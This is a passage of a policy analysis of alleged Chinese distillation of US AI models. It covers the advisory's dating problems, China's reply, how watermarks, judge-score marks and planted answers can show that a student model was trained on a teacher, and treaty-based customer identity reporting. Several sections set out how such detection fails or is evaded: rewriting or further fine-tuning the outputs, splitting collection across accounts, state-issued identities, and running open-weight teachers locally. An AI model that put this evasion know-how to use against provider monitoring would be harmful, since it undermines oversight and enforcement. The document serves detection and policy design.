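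The agencies' phrase for the amount collected, "billions of tokens", is best read as a minimum. They use it for all six companies together and again for Z.AI alone. At 1,000 tokens each, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba alone would total 151 billion tokens.

The advisory is most useful as evidence of purpose because it matches teacher models to student models. It claims, for example, that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and that StepFun used several Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4. But some entries describe something other than illicit distillation. One describes MiniMax using Claude Code to write and refine its own software, which is the product's intended use. The list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run on its own chips without sending OpenAI any requests.

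The agencies make a much weaker claim about state direction. They write that the extraction happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", and elsewhere that Chinese AI companies turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". They do not claim that officials ordered, paid for or organised anything, and the legal test for attributing a company's conduct to a state generally requires more than knowledge. SecureWorld treats the claim of government awareness as an inference and found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory.

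Even as a claim about knowledge, it is vague, because the agencies don't specify who knew, what they knew, or when. By September 2026 any Chinese official could have learned of the accusations from a newspaper, since OpenAI had been making them for 20 months. It would mean much more if officials had known of a particular campaign while it was running.

People who repeat these claims tend to strengthen them. In April, a White House memo quoted by Lawfare accused "foreign entities, principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors", and its headline named China itself as the accused. CyberScoop, reporting on the September advisory, described distillation as a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", but the agencies had written about the companies' own development strategy. A treaty body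 that relied on press reports would think the United States had accused the Chinese state of running the campaigns.

### Models that came out after R1

According to the advisory's section on DeepSeek, the company distilled data from twelve listed American models "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the twelve didn't exist by then.

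| Models in the advisory's list | Released | DeepSeek version they could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023–2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | February to April 2025 | R1's update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, if DeepSeek was very quick, or V3.2 |
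| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

(The list also has "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which probably mean GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released in April 2025.)

Later versions therefore explain much of the problem. If "V3" covers the whole family up to V3.2, every model on the list came out early enough to help train at least one version. The reference to "R1" is harder to defend. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and then merged its reasoning mode into V3.1, so no public version of R1 could have been trained on outputs from Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

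The later versions don't resolve the problem with the collection dates, though. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek can't have been distilling them by the middle of that year. Either the period or the list is wrong. Most likely, someone merged evidence from several periods under one heading, which would be careless but would leave the underlying evidence intact.

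It matters more for the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous. The only teachers on the list that clearly predate it are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, neither of which was a reasoning model. OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, o1, isn't on the list, although OpenAI told Congress in 2025 that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning outputs. In the advisory's section on DeepSeek, the agencies don't explain how they matched the teachers to R1 and V3. The section adds little evidence that DeepSeek built the first R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, but rather more that it kept distilling American models through 2025.

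A treaty inspector would need these details. A state accused of training a particular model on a particular teacher would check the release dates first, and it could use one impossible entry to dismiss the rest.

### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 9 September. In the National Law Review translation, a spokesperson called the accusation baseless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral method that model companies use worldwide, and accused the United States of using its security agencies to serve individual companies. The spokesperson said China was willing to discuss AI with the United States, but promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry urged the United States to "refrain from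 making unfounded accusations or smears".

The ministry's best argument is its charge of double standards. It says that American companies have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own reports. It named no examples, but the practice does occur. Muennighoff and colleagues, for instance, trained their second *s1* student on answers from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid the use that the agencies describe. That difference matters a lot in a contract dispute but much less under a compute cap, where an American laboratory that distilled a Chinese model could be getting round the limit in the same way.

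In its reply, the ministry said the accusation had no basis and defended distillation as normal, but did not say whether the six companies had used false accounts or resellers to reach American models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP. The ministry's denial is also hard to reconcile with the paper in which Alibaba researchers described training Qwen models on GPT-4's output.

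*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complains that the advisory provided no evidence and quotes Liu Wei, a Beijing academic, who objects to "forcibly linking corporate technological activities to the Chinese government". That is a fair objection to some of the press coverage, but the agencies had claimed only that the government probably knew. The ministry's statement, as translated, doesn't address that claim. The ministry rejected the accusation as a whole, so the omission isn't an admission, but it leaves nothing on record from the Chinese government about when it learned of the campaigns or whether it tried to stop them.

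## Traces of the teacher in a suspected student model

A provider can tell from its logs that someone collected its model's answers, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. If the suspected student is public, investigators can look for traces of the teacher in it. If the student's weights are open, they can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, but through an API they usually get only text.

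### How a watermark reaches the student

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in its model's choice of words. In one common version, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random "green list" of possible next tokens, and the model slightly favours tokens on that list. Because the list keeps changing, no word is favoured throughout. A student model trained on the text learns a faint version of this preference, and anyone with the key can test for it.

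The test counts green tokens. Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on each green list, and let *g* be the share of green tokens among *n* tokens that the student wrote, each after a different context. A student that never saw marked text should have *g* close to γ whatever its style, because the key is random. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious upper limit on the probability that luck alone would produce a higher share:

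$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$

If γ is 0.5 and 51% of 10,000 tokens are green, *p* is 0.14, which is weak evidence. If 51% of 100,000 tokens are green, *p* is about 2 × 10^-9.

The formula works only if investigators choose carefully which tokens to count. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) prompted student models with marked text and at first counted phrases that the students could have copied from the prompt. As a result, students that had never trained on marked text got an average *p*-value below 10^-30, which would have wrongly implicated them with near certainty. Excluding those phrases fixed the problem.

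### How much marked text the student must have seen

Sander and colleagues had one 7-billion-parameter model write 100,000 instructions with answers (about 14 million tokens), then trained another model of the same size on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The table shows the smallest marked share at which they reported a clear result.

| Access to the student | Provider kept the answers it sent | Marked share of training text | *p* below |
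|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes | 1% | 10^-30 |
| Text only | Yes | 1% | 10^-10 |
| Open weights | No | 5% | 10^-5 |
| Text only | No | 10% | 10^-5 |

Five per cent of the training text is about 5,000 answers, or 700,000 tokens. Fewer can be enough if investigators have the student's weights and can replay the training answers through it. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) detected three kinds of watermark this way in students trained on 2,000 to 2,400 reasoning traces, all of them watermarked. The final *s1* set has about half as many traces.

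These favourable results don't carry over well to the watermarks that companies now prefer. A green list changes the model's word probabilities and can make its answers worse. Newer schemes leave the probabilities alone and use the key only to replace the random draw among likely words. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tried the 2024 text-only test on students trained on text with a newer watermark. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 29% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 1.3% when it depended on three.

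Their own test did much better. The investigators collect the suspect's answers to a set of questions, along with the teacher's answers under its real key and under 999 decoy keys. They compute how training a small fixed model on each set of answers would change its parameters. After removing the changes common to clean models, they rank the 1,000 keys by how closely each one's change matches the suspect's. If the real key ranks first, *p* is 0.001, because that would happen with a clean student one time in 1,000.

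Across 1,200 students of 24 designs, this test detected 79% with the one-token watermark and 45% with the three-token one, again with 0.1% false alarms. Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the mathematics they were trained on.

Mixing in other data is a bigger problem. With the three-token watermark, Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training traces were marked, and its detection rate exceeded 90% (at a 1% false alarm rate) only when 75% were. This experiment and the 2024 one kept the total amount of training text fixed, so they don't show whether detection depends on the share of marked text or the absolute amount. The difference matters a lot for a state whose fine-tuning set is thousands of times larger.

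### Watermarks already in use

Google watermarks Gemini's text with SynthID. In August, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that future Claude models would use a version of it to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the United Nations University, the watermark covers API traffic worldwide for models launched from 2 August. The exchanges Anthropic counted in its September report date from July or earlier, so this watermark can't help with them.

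Chang and colleagues detected 78% of students trained on text with a three-token SynthID watermark, at a 0.1% false alarm rate. This is probably the closest published result to Anthropic's version, which Anthropic says uses "a few words that come before". But the watermark is sparser in code and factual passages, where the model has less choice of words, and many of the reported campaigns collected code. The watermark also doesn't identify the customer, and a student that carries it may have learned from Claude's text on the open web instead of through a campaign.

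A provider could use a stronger mark, or a separate key, only for accounts it suspects. Xu and colleagues designed such a mark by using a small stand-in for the student to choose the tokens most likely to leave a trace. In the hardest setting they tested, where the student was a different model from the stand-in and returned only text, the mark detected 55% of students without flagging any of 100 clean ones. A plain green list detected 24%. At that strength, however, the teacher got 67% of school maths problems right, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting, so honest customers marked this heavily by mistake would get a worse model.

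### A mark in the grades

A student that uses the teacher only as a judge never trains on its text, so it can't pick up a text watermark. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) puts the watermark in the judge's scores instead. The judge secretly favors certain methods of solving a problem over equally valid alternatives, such as one programming strategy over another. If an answer is good enough, the judge adds 5% of the scale to its score for using the preferred method or subtracts 5% for using the alternative. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, the student drifts towards the preferred methods.

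When GPT-6 Astra graded a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the student's use of the preferred methods rose by 15 to 19 percentage points on programming tests and 9 to 12 on mathematics tests, none of which it had trained on. The audit, designed for a 1% false alarm rate, flagged all eight marked students it checked and none of 40 unmarked ones. These samples are so small that the results are roughly compatible with a true detection rate as low as 70% or a false alarm rate as high as 7%.

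In this experiment, the judge's instructions contained the secret preference. In a real campaign the distiller would write the instructions, so the provider would have to recognise grading requests and skew the scores itself. The distiller could also collect a limited number of verdicts and train its own grader on them, as DeepSeek did with verdicts from V3. The experiments did not test whether the mark would survive that step.

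### Planted answers and hidden traits

A provider can also give suspect accounts false answers to obscure questions and later ask the student the same questions. Suppose it plants 100 answers, each chosen from ten equally plausible ones. A model that hadn't trained on these answers would match about ten by chance, and the probability of it matching 25 or more would be about 1 in 75,000. Paraphrasing the answers wouldn't remove this evidence, because it depends on their meaning rather than their wording.

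There are no good detection figures for planted answers. Jiang tested wrong answers but measured only the harm to the student. Xu and colleagues note that models often fail to reproduce text they trained on and sometimes produce sequences that were not in their training data, so a single match proves little. A filter that keeps only correct answers, like the one DeepSeek used for R1, would also remove most planted errors in mathematics.

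Some traits pass to a student without appearing in the training text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment, first published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a student on the numbers. The student then tends to prefer cats when asked about animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a way to identify such a trait from the change in the student's parameters, without seeing the training data.

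This could help trace distillation, because a developer who searched the data for mentions of cats would find none. But the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, and a state that trained a Qwen model on Claude's answers would not meet that condition. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to a model, so it might not occur with full training either. A developer could also try to filter out the signal, since researchers have found ways to identify which parts of an otherwise harmless dataset carry it, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

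### Writing style and the wrong name

A style classifier learns from writing samples to distinguish between models, then identifies the one a suspect most resembles. Anthropic mentions two signs of AI text, denying one thing in order to assert another and overusing the word "quietly". Many models share these patterns, and a student can learn them from the web.

The closest published error rates are the 3% and 5% from the 2025 tests of resellers, but those tests checked only whether two services ran the same model. Detecting whether one model learned from another is harder because the two can differ in most respects. A style match is weak evidence until investigators know how often models trained on the same web data, but not on the teacher's outputs, also match. Chang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by measuring 43 public models and removing what the models had in common, but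 a classifier that reports only the closest match does not correct for shared traits.

A suspected student's claim that another developer made it is even weaker evidence of distillation, as the case of DeepSeek's V3 showed. A developer who notices the habit can also train it away with a few examples. If a state was trying to hide its teacher, the absence of such claims is therefore almost no evidence against distillation.

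### Matching the student to the logs

Watermark tests could be more useful for a treaty if the provider combined them with its logs. Sander and colleagues tested an open-weight student model that had 5% watermarked text in its training data. They ran watermarked text through the student and varied how much of that text it had trained on. The *p*-value was about 10^-6 when the share was 0.1%, 10^-16 at 5%, and below 10^-30 at 10%.

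A provider that suspected a pool of accounts could replay the answers it had sent them through the suspected student, along with an equal number it had sent to unrelated customers. A much stronger signal from the pool's answers would link the student to those accounts, which the watermark alone can't do. It would also help rule out contamination from the web, which should affect both sets about equally. The comparison requires the student's weights and logs that go back far enough, and nobody seems to have tried it on a real campaign.

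### How the tests can fail

Ordinary development can erase the evidence from a student's text. When Chang and colleagues trained marked students further on unmarked reasoning examples, detection from text alone fell from 100% to 1%, even with the watermark that was easiest to detect and a 1% false alarm rate. The students' maths scores rose by about five points, so a developer would have reason to do this anyway. Further reinforcement learning did not hide the mark. Given the weights and the original training answers, the older test still detected 82% of the students trained on the extra examples.

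Investigators must also guess what the student was taught. Chang and colleagues trained 100 students on one set of maths problems with the three-token watermark. Their test detected 83% of them when it used problems from the same set, 10% when it used school maths problems and 4% when it used code. A negative result therefore applies only to the subjects tested.

Rewriting every answer before training removes a text watermark, as Anthropic acknowledges, though light editing probably doesn't. The rewriting model would need to be good enough not to spoil the answers, but a state could use an open-weight one.

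Testing a hosted model can also produce a misleading positive. If the service forwarded requests to Claude, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, an investigator might find a strong Claude watermark in the responses even if the company's own model had never trained on Claude's output. Running a copy of the weights independently avoids this problem.

The provider could also bias the test, because it holds the key and has an interest in the result. The false alarm rates are valid only if it chose the key before looking at the suspect. If it tried 1,000 keys on a clean model and reported the best one, it could expect a *p*-value of about 0.001 by chance. Depositing a sealed copy of the key with a treaty body before the provider's model went on sale would prevent this.

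A provider could plant watermarked text where a rival's web crawler would collect it. Outsiders might be able to do the same without the watermark key, since *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a model can learn to write with another model's watermark. The paper warned that an adversary could use this to damage the other model's reputation.

All these tests require access to the student model. The companies accused so far mostly sell or publish their models, but a ministry that broke a compute cap would have strong reason to keep its student on its own computers. If inspectors gained access, testing would take little work. Chang and colleagues' test needs answers to 1,900 questions, about a million tokens, and doesn't require the state to hand over the model's weights. But the inspectors would first have to know that the model existed and which teacher's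 key to try.

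## Identity checks as a treaty reporting channel

A provider that had checked who its large customers were could tell inspectors which company to visit and which teacher model's key to try. Banks have followed know-your-customer (KYC) rules of this kind for decades. American officials have proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computers, but not for companies that sell access to AI models.

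### American rules and bills

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covers rented computers on which customers run software they choose. Someone who only sends questions to Claude isn't renting a computer in this sense.

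Cloud companies would record every customer's name, address, phone number, email, means of payment and network addresses. They would verify the identities of foreign customers only, by any method that gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or became inactive. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

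A cloud company would have 15 days to tell BIS once it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. "Knowledge" would include awareness that this was highly probable, so a company couldn't escape the duty by not asking. The report would give the customer's identity and owners, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run and the type of chip. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks, and an American supplier would have 30 days to drop a reseller that had not fixed its failures.

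BIS doesn't appear to have finalised any of this. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, but it relies on a copy from March 2025. The training reports lost their legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. The identity checks rest on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021.

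On 19 November, BIS (2026) issued a rule on a related problem, restricted companies renting advanced American chips in third countries (for the date, see Jones Day's law firm summary, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company from China or another restricted country. An H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far more than the 16 that the student model in the first section's example needed.

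Two features of the rule would be useful in a treaty. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS looks past the direct customer to the ultimate parent company, and counts computing that the customer uses to train or provide models for a restricted company. If a data centre refuses to answer questions about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

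The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In June, CNAS pointed out that BIS also considered answering API requests to be outside those controls. Adding a Chinese laboratory to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, might therefore not legally prevent American providers from serving it.

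Two bills in Congress address this gap. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled technology, including through model APIs. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the State Department regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of the parties responsible. Officials would then have to decide whether to put each party on the Entity List, and could freeze its assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the second bill unanimously in April. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, when WilmerHale still described the first as proposed and Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was urging Congress to pass the second. Each will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January. As CNAS describes them, neither would require a provider to identify its customers.

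Some providers check customers' identities anyway. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its most advanced models, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in countries it doesn't serve. It has also tightened checks on the routes that fraudulent accounts used most, according to Just Security. All the traffic counted in Anthropic's September 2026 report came after the ownership ban, so the ban didn't keep the laboratories out.

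### Who would have to identify themselves

A treaty would have to cover every company that sells access to a model, including cloud platforms and routers, because any one of them may be the only one that knows who the customer is. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that BIS's proposal ignored which companies have access to customer information. The objection would apply even more to models because, according to CNAS, routers have no obligation to share what they know about the people whose requests they forward.

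Checking everyone would be expensive, so a treaty would probably set a volume above which a customer must prove its identity. But a collector can stay under any such limit by opening more accounts. The table shows how many accounts a collector would need to gather three sets of outputs in 90 days without exceeding a given number of output tokens on any account. The dollar figures use the earlier price of $20 per million tokens.

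| Limit per account over 90 days | 6.4 billion tokens (estimate for DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set) | 20 billion (Olmo 3's set) | 65 billion (the 13-million-exchange example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens ($2,000) | 64 | 200 | 650 |
| 10 million tokens ($200) | 640 | 2,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 million tokens ($20) | 6,400 | 20,000 | 65,000 |

A network like the one Anthropic found running more than 20,000 accounts could stay under even the lowest limit, which a large share of paying customers would exceed. The 4.7 million tokens of the final *s1* training set would fit within the middle limit for a single account.

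American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals split large sums into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in itself. A treaty could similarly apply its limit to the combined volume of accounts that share payment details or infrastructure, and make it a breach to split a collection to avoid that limit. The limit would also have to count requests and input text, so that it covered using a model to grade answers.

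### Finding the real owner

Once a customer passes the limit, the provider has to find out who stands behind it. Existing rules use quite different tests.

| Rule | Who counts as the owner |
|---|---|
| BIS proposal, 2024 | An individual with at least 25% of the company or "substantial control" of it |
| Anthropic's terms | Companies in countries it doesn't serve, if they own more than 50% |
| BIS rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Blacklisted companies that own at least 50% |
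| BIS chip rule, November 2026 | The ultimate parent, judged by the location of its headquarters |

(The affiliates rule was on hold until November 2026 under a trade truce, Just Security reported in June.)

Suppose a ministry owns all of company A, A owns 40% of company B, and B opens the account. B passes both 50% tests. A 25% test ought to catch it, but BIS's definition counts only individuals as owners, so the provider would have to identify an official with substantial control over B, which an outsider can rarely do. A treaty about states would need to count government bodies as owners and cover control as well as shares, including who funds the company and who appoints its managers.

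The provider would get most of this information by asking the customer and comparing the answers with company registers. A treaty could require members to answer questions about companies on their registers. It could also adopt the presumption in the November chip rule, so that a customer that refused to name its owners would lose access above the limit.

### What the report would contain and who would read it

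BIS's form for training runs is a reasonable starting point. A treaty version would keep the customer's identity, owners, payment details and dates, but replace the count of training operations with the number of requests and tokens, the models used and the broad subjects of the requests. The provider could also ask which model the customer is training and on what computers. An insurer training a model to sort claim letters could answer easily. A collector might lie, but inspectors could later compare its answers with what they found.

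The first report should give the provider's reasons for suspicion but needn't include any prompts. It should describe a group of linked accounts as one campaign, because a treaty body could do little with thousands of separate account reports.

Under BIS's proposal, companies would report to their own government. A treaty could keep that step, with a national office checking the reports and forwarding the serious ones to the treaty body. This would be simpler legally, since each provider would answer to its own country's law. But the government could then hold back reports about its allies or its own agencies, and forward doubtful ones about rivals. Providers could instead report directly to the treaty body. However, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead that body, and American companies would be reluctant to send it their customer records. As a compromise,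 the provider could send the full report to its government and a sealed copy to the treaty body, which could open the copy in a dispute to check whether the government had left anything out.

The accused state needs to see some of the evidence to answer the charge. At first it might get the company's name, the dates, the teacher model and the query volume, which would be enough for an honest government to investigate. It shouldn't get the list of accounts, because the list could help it evade detection. If a campaign used 1,000 accounts and the provider had found 700, the state could identify the 300 that escaped, and its engineers could work out what those accounts did differently.

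### What happened when banks had to report

*First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, compares BIS's 2024 proposal to the checks that banks make under money-laundering law. Banks also routinely report suspicious behaviour, but BIS only asked for comments on such reporting.

An American bank verifies a customer's identity when it opens an account, then runs software that looks for odd patterns in the transactions. Staff review the alerts. If activity involving $5,000 or more still looks suspicious, the bank generally has 30 days to send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and the customer can't sue the bank over it.

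FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for a 2018 study and found that their software had raised about 16 million alerts in 2017, from which staff filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports with a question or request. If that rate held for all 19, about 25,600 reports led to a follow-up, or one for every 625 alerts. Europol estimated in 2017 that about 10% of reports in the European Union led to further investigation.

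These figures probably understate how useful the reports are. Investigators search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and a report that nobody follows up today may identify an account in a case years later. The Bank Policy Institute's members also want lighter reporting duties. Still, most reports don't start an investigation.

Regulators fine banks for failing to report and rarely for reporting too much. BIS's proposal has the same imbalance. A cloud company that failed to report could be fined $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a person who wilfully broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A false report would be an offence, but a needless one would carry no penalty, so model providers under such a rule would report every insurer and every benchmark run that set off their monitors.

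A company that filed one report for each of 5,000 accounts a week, a number well within the range OpenAI reports acting against, would send 260,000 reports a year. The body receiving them could make no more than 20 surprise inspections in any one country.

A treaty body would have an advantage over FinCEN because it would deal with perhaps a dozen large providers instead of thousands of banks. Its staff could know each provider's analysts, tell them which reports had proved useful, and compare their stated confidence with the outcomes. Banks often get no such feedback, which makes it hard for them to improve their software. The body could also plant test campaigns and measure needless reports as well as missed ones, to give providers a reason to avoid both.

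Unless the treaty also gives inspectors access to the suspected company, a provider's report of distillation would be harder to follow up than a bank's report of equally suspicious activity. Money that leaves one bank usually arrives at another, where investigators can ask for the records, but no second institution records where a model's answers go after they leave the provider.

### Sharing between providers and governments

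Providers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest American developers. CNAS calls the forum a plausible base for faster sharing but notes that xAI, which makes the Grok models, was not a member in June. CNAS would also like the forum to admit routers such as OpenRouter, which have a reason to cooperate because they depend on access to American models.

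CNAS proposes that members share hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and it is very hard to recover a long text from its hash. Social media companies share hashes of terrorist images and videos so that each can remove files the others have found. By comparing hashes, two providers could find out that they had received the same suspicious prompt without showing each other a customer's words.

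Matching hashed prompts across providers would work well against careless campaigns. The fixed prompt that Alibaba added to its requests would produce a match if providers hashed it separately from the question that followed. A collector that sent the same questions to both Claude and GPT would also produce matches. But changing a single word changes the hash, and an honest company testing both models on a public benchmark would match too. Questions forwarded from real users would almost never match.

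American antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act limit even this modest sharing. Antitrust law is the easier problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, because it doesn't include prices or other competitive secrets, and in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust liability. Distillation campaigns buy access through accounts and use no malware, so it isn't clear that either measure covers sharing information about them. The Stored Communications Act allows disclosures that protect a provider's own "rights or property", but it is unsettled whether this covers regular sharing across an industry. CNAS wants official guidance saying that it does, for information that doesn't reveal content.

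Such guidance would still be about American companies helping one another. Every country with a provider would need its own law requiring reports to an international body, and that law would have to explicitly override privacy promises such as Amazon's commitment not to pass on customers' inputs.

In an April memo, the White House promised to share what it knows about distillation with American AI companies. CNAS suggests that the NSA share this information through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already sends warnings to defence contractors. Most of these warnings are unclassified, which would suit AI companies because few have staff with security clearances. The information should help providers find distillation campaigns, but it would complicate a treaty. A provider's report might then be based on a tip from American intelligence, and China would point this out. A treaty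 could require each report to state which findings came from the provider's own records.

### Privacy, cost and commercial secrets

When BIS first sought comments on its plan in 2021, some respondents worried that it would conflict with European and Californian privacy law. BIS replied that the law either did not protect the information or allowed exceptions for it. A treaty raises a more serious concern. People in China who use Claude through a transfer station are breaking Anthropic's rules and perhaps Chinese ones, and a report that named them to a body in which China has a seat could put them in danger. Naming only companies in reports would remove most of this risk, if providers kept individuals' names in their own records unless an independent panel asked for them. This would also give a state a reason to collect model outputs through individuals' accounts, so the panel would have to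 be willing to ask for names.

Keeping copies of identity documents creates a second privacy risk, because someone could steal them. BIS would have allowed only employees who needed the documents to see them. A provider could avoid holding the documents by having a specialist company check them and report only whether the customer passed.

Cost would fall most heavily on small companies. BIS estimated that its rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 American companies, and small resellers account for nearly all of the difference. It assumed that a manager would need two weeks to design a programme, and up to two more for each update. To reduce this work, BIS would let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme. A volume limit would spare most small customers from the check, but not all. The *s1* team's search for good questions used about 210 million tokens, which would have exceeded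 even the highest limit in the table. An identity check would be a minor nuisance for researchers at a well-known university and possibly a serious obstacle for those in countries where official documents are hard to get. Any treaty would need an appeal process for honest customers who fail the check, as BIS's proposal did.

Some respondents also warned BIS that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. A treaty would address this better than a national rule because providers in every member state would ask customers the same questions, but customers could still move to providers outside the treaty.

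Reports would also contain commercial secrets, such as who a provider's largest customers are, how much they buy and what they are building. No company would want a competitor, or a foreign government that supports one, to see this. Inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention already handle similar information about chemical companies under strict confidentiality rules. But a leak of a provider's report would do more damage, because it would also reveal something about how the provider detects campaigns.

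*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, questioned whether the cost of identity checks was justified. It objected that nearly a decade after the United States declared a national emergency over cyberattacks, the government had published little about the exact threat the checks would address. That objection is weaker for distillation, because providers have published volumes, dates and company names. However, evidence is lacking that identity checks would have prevented any of the distillation they reported.

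### Genuine documents from a cheating state

In 2021, some respondents told BIS that its identity checks would fail because attackers are skilled enough to get around them. Resellers already do this with bought accounts and borrowed cards. A state has a further advantage because it issues the identity documents. Banks' checks work, to the extent that they do, because a money launderer usually can't print a genuine passport or register a company under an invented owner without risking arrest. A government can do both, and a provider checking the documents would find nothing wrong.

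Identity checks could still help by raising the number of identities a campaign needs. If each account had a limit of 10 million tokens and required its own identity, collecting 65 billion tokens without passing the limit would take 6,500 people or companies, each with its own payment method and address. An intelligence service could arrange that, but any of those people might talk, and the provider can check the addresses.

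The other benefit is that governments would have to vouch for their own companies. Suppose the treaty required a member state to confirm the owners of any company on its register that exceeded the limit. If China confirmed that a private trader owned company B, and inspectors later found that a ministry controlled it, the false confirmation would itself be a breach by the Chinese state, whether or not anyone could show who had ordered the distillation.

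The state could say that the company had deceived its registrar, which might be true in one or two cases. More likely, it would avoid the question by registering its companies in a country outside the treaty. Providers would then have to treat large customers from non-members with more suspicion than those from members. That would be unfair to most customers from non-members, but it would give their governments a reason to join.

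## Teacher models that provider monitoring cannot see

In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the office downloaded the model's parameters and ran them on its own servers, without sending any requests to Z.AI. If CAISI had used the answers to train a student model, Z.AI would have had no account or traffic to monitor.

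A state breaking a treaty could collect outputs in the same way. It could also use a provider outside the treaty, a model made by one of its own companies, or outputs that others had already collected.

| Source of the outputs | Who could have a record of the requests | What it costs the state |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the state's own machines | Only the state | Its own chips, and a weaker teacher |
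| Provider outside the treaty | The provider, which has no duty to report | A foreign company, and perhaps its government, may notice |
| Model from a domestic company | The company, which answers to the state | The teacher is only as good as domestic companies can build |
| Outputs that others have collected | The original provider, whose logs show other people's requests | Someone else chose the questions and the teacher |

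Running a strong open-weight model takes few chips. GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model, has about 750 billion parameters, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. It would need about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, the format CAISI used to run GLM-5.2. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes. Assuming they generate 5,000 tokens a second, they would take 15 days to produce 6.4 billion tokens.

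The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists the open-weight GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers. This may be a case that provider monitoring could not see. If Moonshot ran the model on its own chips, the agencies must have learned of this use from something other than a provider's logs, perhaps intelligence or a published dataset.

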